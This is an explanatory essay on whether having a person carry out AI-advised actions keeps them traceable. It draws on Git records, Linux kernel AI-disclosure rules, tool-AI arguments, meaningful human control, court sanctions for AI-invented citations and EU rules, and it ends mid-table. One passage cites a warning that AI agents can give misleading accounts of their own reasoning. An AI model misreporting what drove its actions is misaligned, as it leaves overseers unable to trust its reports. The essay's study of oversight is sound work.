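# Does having a person carry out AI-advised decisions keep them traceable and understandable?

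## What makes an action legible?

Organisations increasingly use *human execution*, an arrangement in which artificial intelligence (AI) advises or drafts and a person performs the consequential act. For example, a language model drafts a contract and a lawyer sends it, or a model writes a program and an engineer releases it. One reason defenders give for this arrangement is that if a person takes each consequential step, somebody can later find out who did what and why. Whether that holds depends on what the record contains and whether the person understood what they released.

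*Legibility* is the degree to which an outsider can find out from the record who acted, what they did, what the thing they acted on contained, and why they acted. The outsider may be a colleague who joins the team a year later, an auditor, a judge or a patient. The thing acted on or released is the *artifact*: code, a document, a contract, a medical note, a plan. Legibility therefore comes down to four questions:

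1. Who acted?
2. What act did they perform?
3. What did the artifact contain?
4. For what reasons did they act?

A record can show clearly who acted, what they did or why, and still be useless on the other points. When several administrators share one account, the log lists every command but doesn't show who typed which. A courier's receipt records a name, a time and a delivery, but not what was in the box. An unsigned memo may explain a decision at length without showing which official made it. A resignation letter that cites "personal reasons" gives a reason but explains very little.

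In the social sciences, the word "legibility" has another use, associated mostly with the political scientist James C. Scott. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) summarises his account of how states rename, measure and standardise what they govern, so that an official "stranger" can identify people and places without local help. One of his examples is a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. Residents manage well with these names but an ambulance dispatcher cannot, so on state maps the road is Route 77. Scott also describes the harm such schemes can do. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside, and peasants responded by building houses with as few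 openings as possible.

For human execution, legibility has a narrower sense than Scott's. It concerns the record of particular acts and implies nothing about how states should govern. It also covers reasons, which a road number doesn't need. As in Scott's account, the test is whether a stranger can understand the record without a local guide. His warning also applies, because a record designed for strangers preserves only what its format has room for.

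### A 4,000-line merge

An invented case illustrates the four questions. An engineer maintains the code that decides when and how often a company's payment system retries failed card payments, and that code has become unreliable. She describes the problem to a language model, which writes a 4,000-line replacement. The replacement passes the automated tests, and she merges it into the shared code the company runs, with the one-line message "Rework payment retry logic". Eight months later, some customers pay twice for the same order, and a new colleague opens the project's history to find out why.

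Software teams keep that history in a version-control system, very often Git, which stores each saved step as a "commit". According to the Git manual, a commit contains the identifiers of the commits it builds on, the author's name, email address and date, the committer's name, email address and time, and a comment. It also contains a hash of the project's files, according to *Struct git_object::Commit*, a programmer's reference page on Docs.rs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the files' contents, so changing the files would change the hash. The colleague can list every line that changed by comparing the merge with the commit before it.

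| Question | What the colleague finds | What the colleague cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The engineer's name and email address | Whether a person or a model wrote the lines |
| What act did they perform? | A merge, with its date and time | Whether she read the change first, and how much of it |
| What did the artifact contain? | The exact text of all 4,000 lines | What she understood those lines to do |
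| For what reasons did they act? | "Rework payment retry logic" | Why the code has this design, and why she judged it ready |

Some of the entries in the middle column are weaker than they look. Git takes the name from settings that the user types in, and the cryptographic signature that would support it is optional. The message is free text. Git has no field for reasons, and a four-word message is valid.

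The exact text, however, is a real strength, because few other kinds of work leave behind a complete copy of what was released, together with every earlier version. But people can have the text without knowing what it does, and an artifact can be too large or too opaque for the person who signs it to understand. The colleague who finds the cause of the double charges will find it by studying the code, and the engineer's name is useful mainly because it identifies someone to ask.

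### Authorship, review, approval and execution

"The engineer did it" can refer to at least four jobs. Authorship is producing the content, review is examining it, approval is deciding that it may go ahead, and execution is performing the act that puts it into effect. In the payment example, the model was the author, and the engineer approved and executed the change with the same click. The history shows one name for all of this, and nobody can tell from it whether a review took place.

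A *sign-off* is a recorded act by which a named person approves an artifact or adopts it as their own. In practice, people often leave it unclear which of the two a signer meant. Git partly separates these roles by recording the author and the committer separately. For example, when an author lacks permission to write to the project, someone else commits the work.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, separate the jobs further with tags, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message. "Acked-by" means the named person knows of the change and does not object, but it does not imply a detailed review. "Tested-by" means the person ran the change successfully in some environment. "Reviewed-by" means the person did a technical review and knows of no serious remaining problem.

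The oldest difficulty is with "Signed-off-by", which Engelhardt (2007) described as having two uses in a message to the kernel's mailing list. Original submitters put it on their own work, and maintainers, who look after a part of the kernel and pass changes upwards, added it to track a patch's path. A maintainer's sign-off did not imply, at that time, that they had looked at the patch in depth. This was one developer's informal summary, but he offered it in a discussion about whether reviewers needed a formal statement of their own, so others evidently saw the gap too.

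A small patch from July 2026 shows that a careful record can explain a change and still omit the maintainer's doubts about applying it. The patch, posted by the maintainer Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, adds two lines to the kernel's documentation and removes six. Its message gives the reason for the change in two sentences, followed by the sign-off of Christian Brauner, who wrote the patch, the names of three reviewers, an identifier that leads back to the original email, and Corbet's own sign-off. An outsider could answer all four questions from this in a minute. But in the covering email, Corbet wrote that he was nervous about applying the patch, because he did not think it was his role to set such policy, and that he had simplified Brauner's explanation of it. The commit message doesn't mention his doubts, and his sign-off there has the same form as Brauner's.

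### Attribution and answerability

*Attribution* means linking an act to an identified person or system. *Answerability* means that the person named can give their reasons for acting. The colleague in the payment example can attribute the merge within seconds, but can't tell from the history whether the engineer could explain it.

The contrast comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility, where Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a complete theory needs three distinct conceptions of responsibility. Talbert (2016) describes them in a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Attributability concerns character. Some acts and attitudes reveal what kind of agent a person is, and other people respond to these with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns judgment, and it supports the comparative question "Why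 did you F instead of not-F?", where F stands for any act. Accountability concerns a person's regard for others, and people typically respond to it with anger or gratitude.

Shoemaker's case for separating attributability from answerability rests on examples such as the mother of a serial killer who goes on caring for her son although she judges him worthless. He holds that her care reflects on who she is but involves no judgment she could defend. Smith (2012) rejects this in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrows Shoemaker's title. In Smith's view, the mother does have reasons, which lie in her shared history with her son, and answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to demands to justify it. Nobody is responsible for their height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a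 request for an explanation, not for a justification. Smith concedes that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement over the mother and similar cases.

Records do not depend on how that argument is settled, but the terms as defined above differ from the philosophers'. Attribution requires much less than Shoemaker's attributability. It has nothing to do with character, and an investigator can attribute an act to software. Answerability is more demanding than Smith's. For Smith it is enough that the agent had reasons and that others can reasonably expect her to defend them; she need not remember them or ever have thought about them consciously. By that standard the engineer is answerable for the merge however little of it she read, and probably for the failure to read as well, since Smith includes many unintentional omissions. Under the definition used for records, she is answerable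 only if she can give the reasons, and a person may be the right one to ask and still be unable to give any. Accountability in Shoemaker's sense, which involves anger and blame, is a different subject.

Shoemaker's comparative question also shows that the fourth question, "Why?", can mean the reasons for the act or the reasons for the design. Suppose the colleague asks the engineer why she merged the change instead of sending it back. She can probably answer that the tests passed and the old code was failing. He then asks why the new code schedules retries in a queue instead of using a timer. To answer that as her own choice, she would have to have compared the two, and if the model offered a single design, she never did. The queue is then a little like height in Smith's example, because there is some explanation of how it got there, but that explanation was never her reason. With model-written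 work, a person may have considered only the reasons for the act.

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, makes a related argument about AI in general. Walton imagines a recruiter who works from a shortlist ranked by a system trained on the firm's past hiring to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override the ranking at any point, and the firm can name who signed off on each decision, but she never examined the definition of merit built into the ranking. Walton says this kind of human control closes an "attributive gap", because the outcome can always be traced to someone, but leaves an "answerability gap", because that person never exercised judgment over the standard used to make the decision. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its case is as hypothetical as the payment merge, so it shows that the first gap can be closed while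 the second stays open, but not how often this happens. It also lists the points at which judgment tends to drop out: the ends the system serves, the standards for its output, verification, acceptance, and the final form. An engineer could write a sentence about each of these in a commit message, but Git doesn't require it.

### Advice and action

An AI system that advises returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI *agent*, in the engineering sense, is a model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the last result. The word is contentious. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves it for beings that act with forethought and intentionality and can regulate and reflect on themselves, and holds that current machines do not. The engineering sense does not imply that they do. For a record, the important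 fact is which system or person issued the command. When an AI only advises, the person performs the logged actions, whereas an agent performs many of them itself, even if it runs under the person's account.

Much real work falls between the two. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an assistant hunting for bugs should try to reproduce the fault, write a fix, build and check it, commit it with a detailed message, and identify the maintainers who should receive it. The assistant must not add a "Signed-off-by" tag or send anything itself. A human has to review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. This is still human execution, because a person submits the fix to the maintainers. But by then the software has taken many steps, including writing the commit message, so the explanation an outsider later reads is the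 model's. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that kernel developers now also use models to review patches and to create and edit commit messages.

An outsider can allow for this only if the record includes *provenance*, the origin and history of the artifact, including which parts a model produced and from what instructions. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* required only an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. The patch that Corbet posted in July 2026 would have replaced those details with "LLM". Another developer in that thread, Konstantin Ryabitsev, showed how contributors could add what the model had done, such as design, code generation or tests. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags.

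Earlier that month Jeff Layton had proposed abolishing the requirement. He argued that not everyone complied, that the tags gave AI companies free advertising, and that it was unclear why anyone wanted the information. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in a mailing list reply that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. By mid-October Hackaday described the tag's removal as decided, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called it a proposal. The current Linux kernel documentation has no section on the tag and refers readers to separate guidelines on generated content.

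In the invented case, the engineer's company has no such tag either. Her colleague could learn from the history that a model wrote the retry code only if the engineer had said so in her message, but she wrote only "Rework payment retry logic".

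## Why would routing actions through a person leave a better record?

The engineer's colleague could find little more than her name and the date of the merge. Defenders of human execution can reply that a name is more useful than it looks, because people add things to a record that software doesn't. Their case has five premises, each supporting an answer to at least one of the four questions.

1. A person has a stable legal identity. This supports "Who acted?"
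2. Institutions already record what people do. This supports "Who acted?" and "What act did they perform?"
3. Other people can question the person afterwards. This supports "For what reasons did they act?" and, if the person knows the artifact well, "What did the artifact contain?"
4. An AI system that hands its work to a person has to put it in a form people can read. This supports "What did the artifact contain?" and, where the advice comes with an explanation, "For what reasons did they act?"
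5. A person who expects questions acts on reasons they can state. This supports "For what reasons did they act?"

If all five hold, an outsider can answer the four questions more easily when a person performs the consequential act than when software does. The claim is comparative because AI agents also leave logs, often detailed ones.

### What each premise contributes

The simplest reason is that a person's identity lasts. The engineer remains the same legal person when she changes her job, surname or email address, and a court can still summon her. A model's identity is less stable, because its developer can replace it with a new version under the same product name, many copies can run at once, and an agent may work through an employee's account. However, the company is also a legal person, and an outsider could attribute the retry code to the company even if no human had touched it. Having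 a person carry out the change makes it possible to attribute it more specifically, to the individual who dealt with it.

Institutions also have many established ways to record what people do. Hospital charts, bank payment authorisations and Git commits all record a name and a time, so an organisation can keep using them if people still carry out the actions. But these formats developed around work that people mostly did themselves. A name can now reflect a wider range of involvement than it used to, and readers who know the old practice may overestimate how much the named person did.

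A person who carried out an action can be questioned about it later, which helps because nobody writing a record can foresee everything a reader will want to know. A commit template is unlikely to include a prompt about why retries go into a queue, but a colleague can ask. He could also ask a model, although Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. People's stated reasons are not always their real ones either. The name in the record directs readers to someone who may know more, but it doesn't improve the rest of the record, and it loses its value if that person has left, has forgotten, or never knew.

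The handover premise depends instead on format. Programs can pass work to each other in any format both can process, but a person needs sentences, figures or a diagram. An organisation can keep those for others to read, but only if somebody saves them. The engineer's conversation with the model was probably the fullest explanation of the retry code that ever existed, and none of it went into the project's history.

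Even when the AI's output is in a readable form, the person may not read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In such cases, the person reads a short text while a longer one takes effect. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided and users have a real incentive to scrutinise the output. A 4,000-line change with a long commentary may well fail the first condition.

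The last premise is a claim about psychology. Suppose a loan officer knows that applicants can appeal. She then has a motive to refuse only for reasons she could state in a letter, and if an AI system recommends a refusal without giving any, she must find a reason or not follow the recommendation. Expecting questions would affect her decision as well as her explanation. But she might instead decide first and look for a reason afterwards, which would produce the same letter. The effect also presumably depends on someone sometimes asking. Spatola, a social psychologist, argues that time pressure and productivity targets push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance, so the premise is likely to be weakest in the offices that process the most cases.

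### Tool AI and its successors

This five-part argument is a reconstruction. It draws on writers who wanted people to keep control of advanced AI, mainly for safety reasons. The claim about records has to be pieced together from what they said in passing about inspection and responsibility.

The earliest is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected, among other things, that the group neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn.

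Agents and tools both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool gives the user a summary of the calculation, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

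The handover premise comes from Karnofsky's tool, which is also meant to summarize the alternatives, though the premise doesn't require that. With such a summary, the user could answer Shoemaker's comparative question. If the model had offered the engineer a timer as well as a queue, with a score for each, she could have had a reason to choose the queue over the timer.

He expected a very advanced tool to allow "transparent views" into its reasoning and predictions, which the user would look at before acting in order to avoid catastrophe. His case does not involve investigators who arrive eight months later. He was also willing to let developers drop particular steps of human review, such as the review of proposals to collect more data, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. That makes sense if the person is there as a safeguard, but if the person is there to leave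 a record, dropping the step loses part of that record however well the system performs.

Everyday practice also seems to move towards automation. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described how he writes a script that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He called this a natural progression. If he is right, organisations often have people carry out actions only until software can do so reliably, and the records produced by human execution stop at that point.

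*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single all-purpose agent. Drexler expected competition to favour direct AI control in fast tactical work such as missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and he thought people could keep making them with little loss, since a system able to decide well could instead suggest good options. He thought leaders would want to keep this role because handing over decisions at higher and higher levels would bring increasing risk for declining benefit, an argument that doesn't depend on what the records would show afterwards.

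The services he describes would aid legibility by producing information that people can examine. AI design systems could explore a proposal's risks, failure modes and perverse consequences and report them to users and regulators. In biomedical research, systems could describe a complex plan by its expected effects on human beings, so that people could oversee it. A report to a regulator comes close to what legibility requires, because the regulator is an outsider.

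Yet Drexler also allowed that a decision maker in a hurry could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". If someone saved the menu, the record would show quite well who chose, what they chose and what the other options were, but it would contain almost nothing about why. This was not a defect for Drexler, because his subject was who holds authority, and a person who makes a gut choice exercises authority as fully as one who deliberates.

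Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He recommends "Tool AI" instead, and wants the more powerful Tool AI systems built from components, some of them ordinary software, that work together in ways people can monitor and understand. He notes that AI components could exchange information more efficiently in less intelligible forms, but says human understanding should take priority. This extends the handover premise from the final output to the exchanges between components, even where no person is waiting to receive them.

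Aguirre argues that nobody can hold an AI system responsible, so the law must hold the people and organisations behind it responsible instead. This is close to the premise about legal identity. He also expects fault to be hard to trace, because the systems are complex, their operation is not understood, and many parties may contribute to one dangerous output. He therefore proposes strict liability for developers and operators of the most dangerous systems, shared among all the responsible parties. Strict liability applies by default without proof of fault, so it can work without a good record.

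Aguirre would return to ordinary fault-based liability for "passive" systems, which can do very little without direct human involvement. He treats them more lightly because he considers them safer and easier to manage. He doesn't make the legibility argument that courts can use fault where a person took each step. He hopes that developers who want to qualify for the lighter rules will keep records.

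### The tracing condition

Aguirre wants Tool AI to remain under "meaningful human control", by which he partly means that people are centrally involved in what the system does and do not delegate key decisions to it. The phrase became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out to give it a philosophical basis, because policymakers and engineers were using it without a detailed theory of what it meant.

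They propose two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The "tracing" condition concerns the people themselves. Philosophers of responsibility use the word for cases such as the drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases with many people and intelligent machines. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both of these requirements:

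- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and the effects its use may have;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it. Nobody intends any misuse, and a complete file could list every person involved, with dates, but the condition would still not be met.

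Understanding can also be demanding. Drawing on Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it could comply with humanitarian law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. An official procedure can require the general to weigh all this without making the general able to do so.

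So a name on a record is not enough for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being "in the loop" does not amount to control, since a person may have too little information or too few options to influence the process. Spatola similarly criticizes current American policy on AI in government, fearing that officials will confuse "human presence with human judgment".

Tracing does not require human execution. The person who understands may be a designer, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that meaningful control always needs an operator who decides on each attack shortly before it happens. A weapon could in principle satisfy the tracing condition with nobody at the controls, and having a person approve every step might not be enough to satisfy it. Their account therefore supports having people who understand, wherever they are in the chain, but gives only limited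 support to routing actions through a person.

The condition can also hold without any record, because a designer can understand a system thoroughly and leave no evidence for an outsider to check. Their practical proposals would help. For automated cars, they recommend new training and licensing for drivers, and an outsider can check a licence. They also argue that operators should find out in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this unduly difficult.

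Their second requirement bears on the premise that people who expect to be questioned will act on reasons they can state. They cite several writers who argue that relying on computers for decisions can reduce people's sense of responsibility for the consequences. If so, someone may be formally open to questioning without feeling that they are, and a stricter legal duty would not necessarily change how they feel. They report no experiment of their own, but the argument is a reason not to assume that people advised by an AI will still expect to be questioned.

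### The act and the artifact

The engineer might well meet both requirements. She knows that language models write plausible code that is sometimes wrong, that an error in payment code can cost customers money, and that colleagues will come to her if it does. She could still have no idea how the 4,000 lines work. If understanding the "effects" of using the model includes understanding the code it wrote, then the condition presupposes the understanding that is in doubt.

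The argument for human execution has the same gap. Its points about legal identity, institutional records, being questioned and expecting to be questioned all concern a person who acts at a particular time. Only the handover premise applies to the artifact, and it ensures that the artifact is in a form people can read, but not that anyone reads it.

For many acts this hardly matters. When a clerk refunds a customer £40 for a broken kettle, a record of who approved the refund, when and why contains nearly everything an outsider would need to know. Merging code is different because the act takes a second and is much the same for four lines as for 4,000, while the consequences depend on what the lines do.

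Another commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that his example, driving directions, is probably fine, but that directions can also be "big and complicated plans for something important" which people follow without really understanding why. The commenter expected most of the benefits of very advanced AI to come from such plans. If that is right, a record of what people did will explain the least in the cases where they gain the most from AI advice.

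## What do laws and professional rules take a signature to mean?

Signing a document is as quick as merging code, however long the document is. Laws and professional rules therefore attach conditions to signatures. These vary by field, so an executive certifying a company's accounts may face different conditions from a clinician signing a medical note. Some rules require only that the signer be identified. Others require the signer to have reviewed the document, or made a reasonable inquiry into whether it is sound. A rule could also require the signer to understand the document, which would do the most to help an outsider find out later what it contained and why someone released it.

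### A signature with a stated meaning

In the payment example, nobody could tell whether the engineer's name meant that she had written the code, reviewed it or just let it through. American drug and device companies must avoid that ambiguity in electronic records they sign under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. Section 11.50 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 11.50) requires each signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature. *Signature manifestations*, the rule's text on the government's eCFR website, gives "review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" as examples of meanings. The name, date, time and meaning must appear in any readable copy, including a printout, so an outsider can see them without the company's software.

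Neighbouring sections of Part 11, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2024), cover the link between a signature and its record, and the controls on passwords and identification codes. Records kept under these rules therefore show who acted much more reliably than Git records, where users type in their own names.

But the rule doesn't define "review". BioPharm International, a trade magazine, printed a question from a company whose auditor had objected to its documents. The documents often listed the names and titles of up to ten reviewers, but the company had not defined what each one was responsible for reviewing and did not know how to make the signatures more precise. The magazine replied that the regulations offer little detail, and quoted European Union (EU) guidelines, which require only that appropriate and authorised people approve, sign and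 date documents containing instructions.

Under 21 CFR 11.50, the engineer would have had to state what her signature meant, and the honest answer was "approval". Her colleague would then have known not to treat her as the author. He still couldn't have told how many of the 4,000 lines she had read, because the section sets no standard for approval, and people can truthfully say they approved something they haven't read.

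### Reasonable inquiry and invented cases

American lawyers sign under a stricter rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. They must sign the papers they file, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. According to the legal website Counsel Stack, a lawyer who presents a paper certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge and belief, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An honest belief is not enough. In *Business Guides* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for the US Supreme Court that the standard of inquiry is objective and also binds clients who sign papers themselves.

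Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and volume numbers, and lawyers have cited these in briefs they signed. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such filings. It listed 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

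These are mostly decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, so they don't measure how often parties do this. More than half of the American entries involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill counts 14 American entries involving lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025 and, by October, 361 for 2026.

When Judge Failla ruled in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* in February 2026, she knew exactly who had signed a brief and what it contained, but she couldn't get a coherent account of how it was produced. The brief, signed by the lawyer Steven Feldman, cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

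Others could easily check the filed text. Two days after the filing, a lawyer for another defendant emailed Feldman a list of the false citations. The court also knew from the signature whom to summon. But Feldman gave several inconsistent explanations under oath. Failla considered whether a model had invented the cases in the first draft or a checking program had introduced them later, and concluded that Feldman had misused AI and never properly verified the results. She entered judgment against his client, citing his repeated false filings and evasive answers. She added that even on his own account he had broken Rule 11, because lawyers must read the authorities they cite.

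A signature is even less informative about where a document's text came from. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) recounts that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal after many commenters replied that existing rules already required accurate filings.

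When a court later received a brief with 16 fabricated quotations, the judges had to work out for themselves how it had been produced. The only lawyer who had signed it blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", so the court searched the case summaries on several legal websites and found none of the quotations. She did not admit using AI until the judges asked her directly, and they rejected her claim that she had used it just to organise her arguments. The court fined her $2,500.

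Cases often never establish which AI tool a lawyer used. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Vaquill's count, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". This may be partly because judges can rule on a false citation without knowing which tool the lawyer used.

A signature can even misidentify the person who acted. According to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*, a lawyer in litigation involving a company called LiveVideo let other people use his court filing account for papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief with his typed signature still contained a chatbot's line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text".

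Courts have begun to spell out what a reasonable inquiry involves. One American state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A clerk with access to a legal database could do most of that. In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that lawyers must also confirm that the cases "stand for the propositions for which they are cited", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports. That requires someone to understand both the case and the argument that relies on it.

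Leaving the check to software is risky. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that specialised legal research tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the Sixth Circuit ruled in April 2026 that a lawyer's duty to verify applies whatever tools they use.

### The kernel's certificate

The Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by" line certifies less than its wording suggests. A developer who adds it agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement mainly about licensing. The developer certifies that they wrote the change, based it on suitably licensed work, or received it from someone who certified the same, and that they may submit it under the project's licence. The words "I understand" in the certificate refer only to the contribution being public and the project keeping a record of it indefinitely.

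This legal purpose is why AI agents may not add the line. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The submitter must also review AI-generated code, which the certificate does not require, so a sign-off on AI-assisted work should mean more than it did for Engelhardt's maintainers in 2007.

But the line looks the same in both cases, so a reader can draw that inference only if they know a model was involved. Layton's patch to abolish the "Assisted-by" tag would have kept the list of human duties but deleted both the instruction to disclose and a warning that failing to acknowledge advanced coding tools could impede a patch's acceptance.

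It is also unclear how consistently developers follow the rule. Kernel maintainers broadly agreed at a 2025 summit that a human must be accountable for every patch. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a documented policy, promised to write one but did not commit to enforcing it.

One instruction in the current Linux kernel documentation would help an outsider more directly. It says an assistant must state explicitly if it could not reproduce the bug, or could not build or test a fix. The reason given is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

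### Logs, oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies more on rules for systems and organisations than on individual signatures. Many of the duties it imposes concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

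Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it functioned. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. In the payment example, the colleague started looking eight months after the merge. If these rules had applied and the company had kept its logs for only six months, the logs might already have been deleted.

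The Act also doesn't generally require logs to show which person relied on a result. For example, the log of a system that ranks job applicants need not identify the recruiter who looked at the ranking. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, and those logs must identify the people who verified the results. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm such a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum work.

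Article 14 also comes close to requiring overseers to understand the system. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

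This resembles the first half of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition and has the same limit. An overseer can know that a system is often wrong about applicants with unusual careers without knowing why it ranked one of them eleventh. The overseer also doesn't certify anything, because the duties fall on the organisations.

Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. It covers most types of high-risk system on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused loan applicant could therefore ask what the credit score contributed. However,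 the article doesn't require anyone to record their reasons when they decide, so a bank could presumably put the explanation together afterwards.

The EU has postponed most of this. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 depends on the same list, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The engineer's merge would fall outside these duties anyway, because writing payment retry code is not on the list.

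### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it might seem that organisations could easily avoid it by having an employee issue each decision.

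The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed that route in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An applicant was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for details. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

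The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant could not get the details from SCHUFA, which had them, and the lender generally would not have them. The lender's employee would be in much the same position as Walton's recruiter, who signed off on hires without examining the standard behind the ranking.

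The ruling doesn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, so it is hard to tell how much independent judgment an employee must exercise to change the legal result. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 are a little more specific. They say human oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They also recommend that organisations record how far people were involved and at what stage, information that the engineer's project history lacks.

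### Which rules require understanding?

None of these rules requires the signer to understand the whole artifact.

| Rule | Must the record identify a person? | What must people do? | Must they understand the artifact? |
|---|---|---|---|
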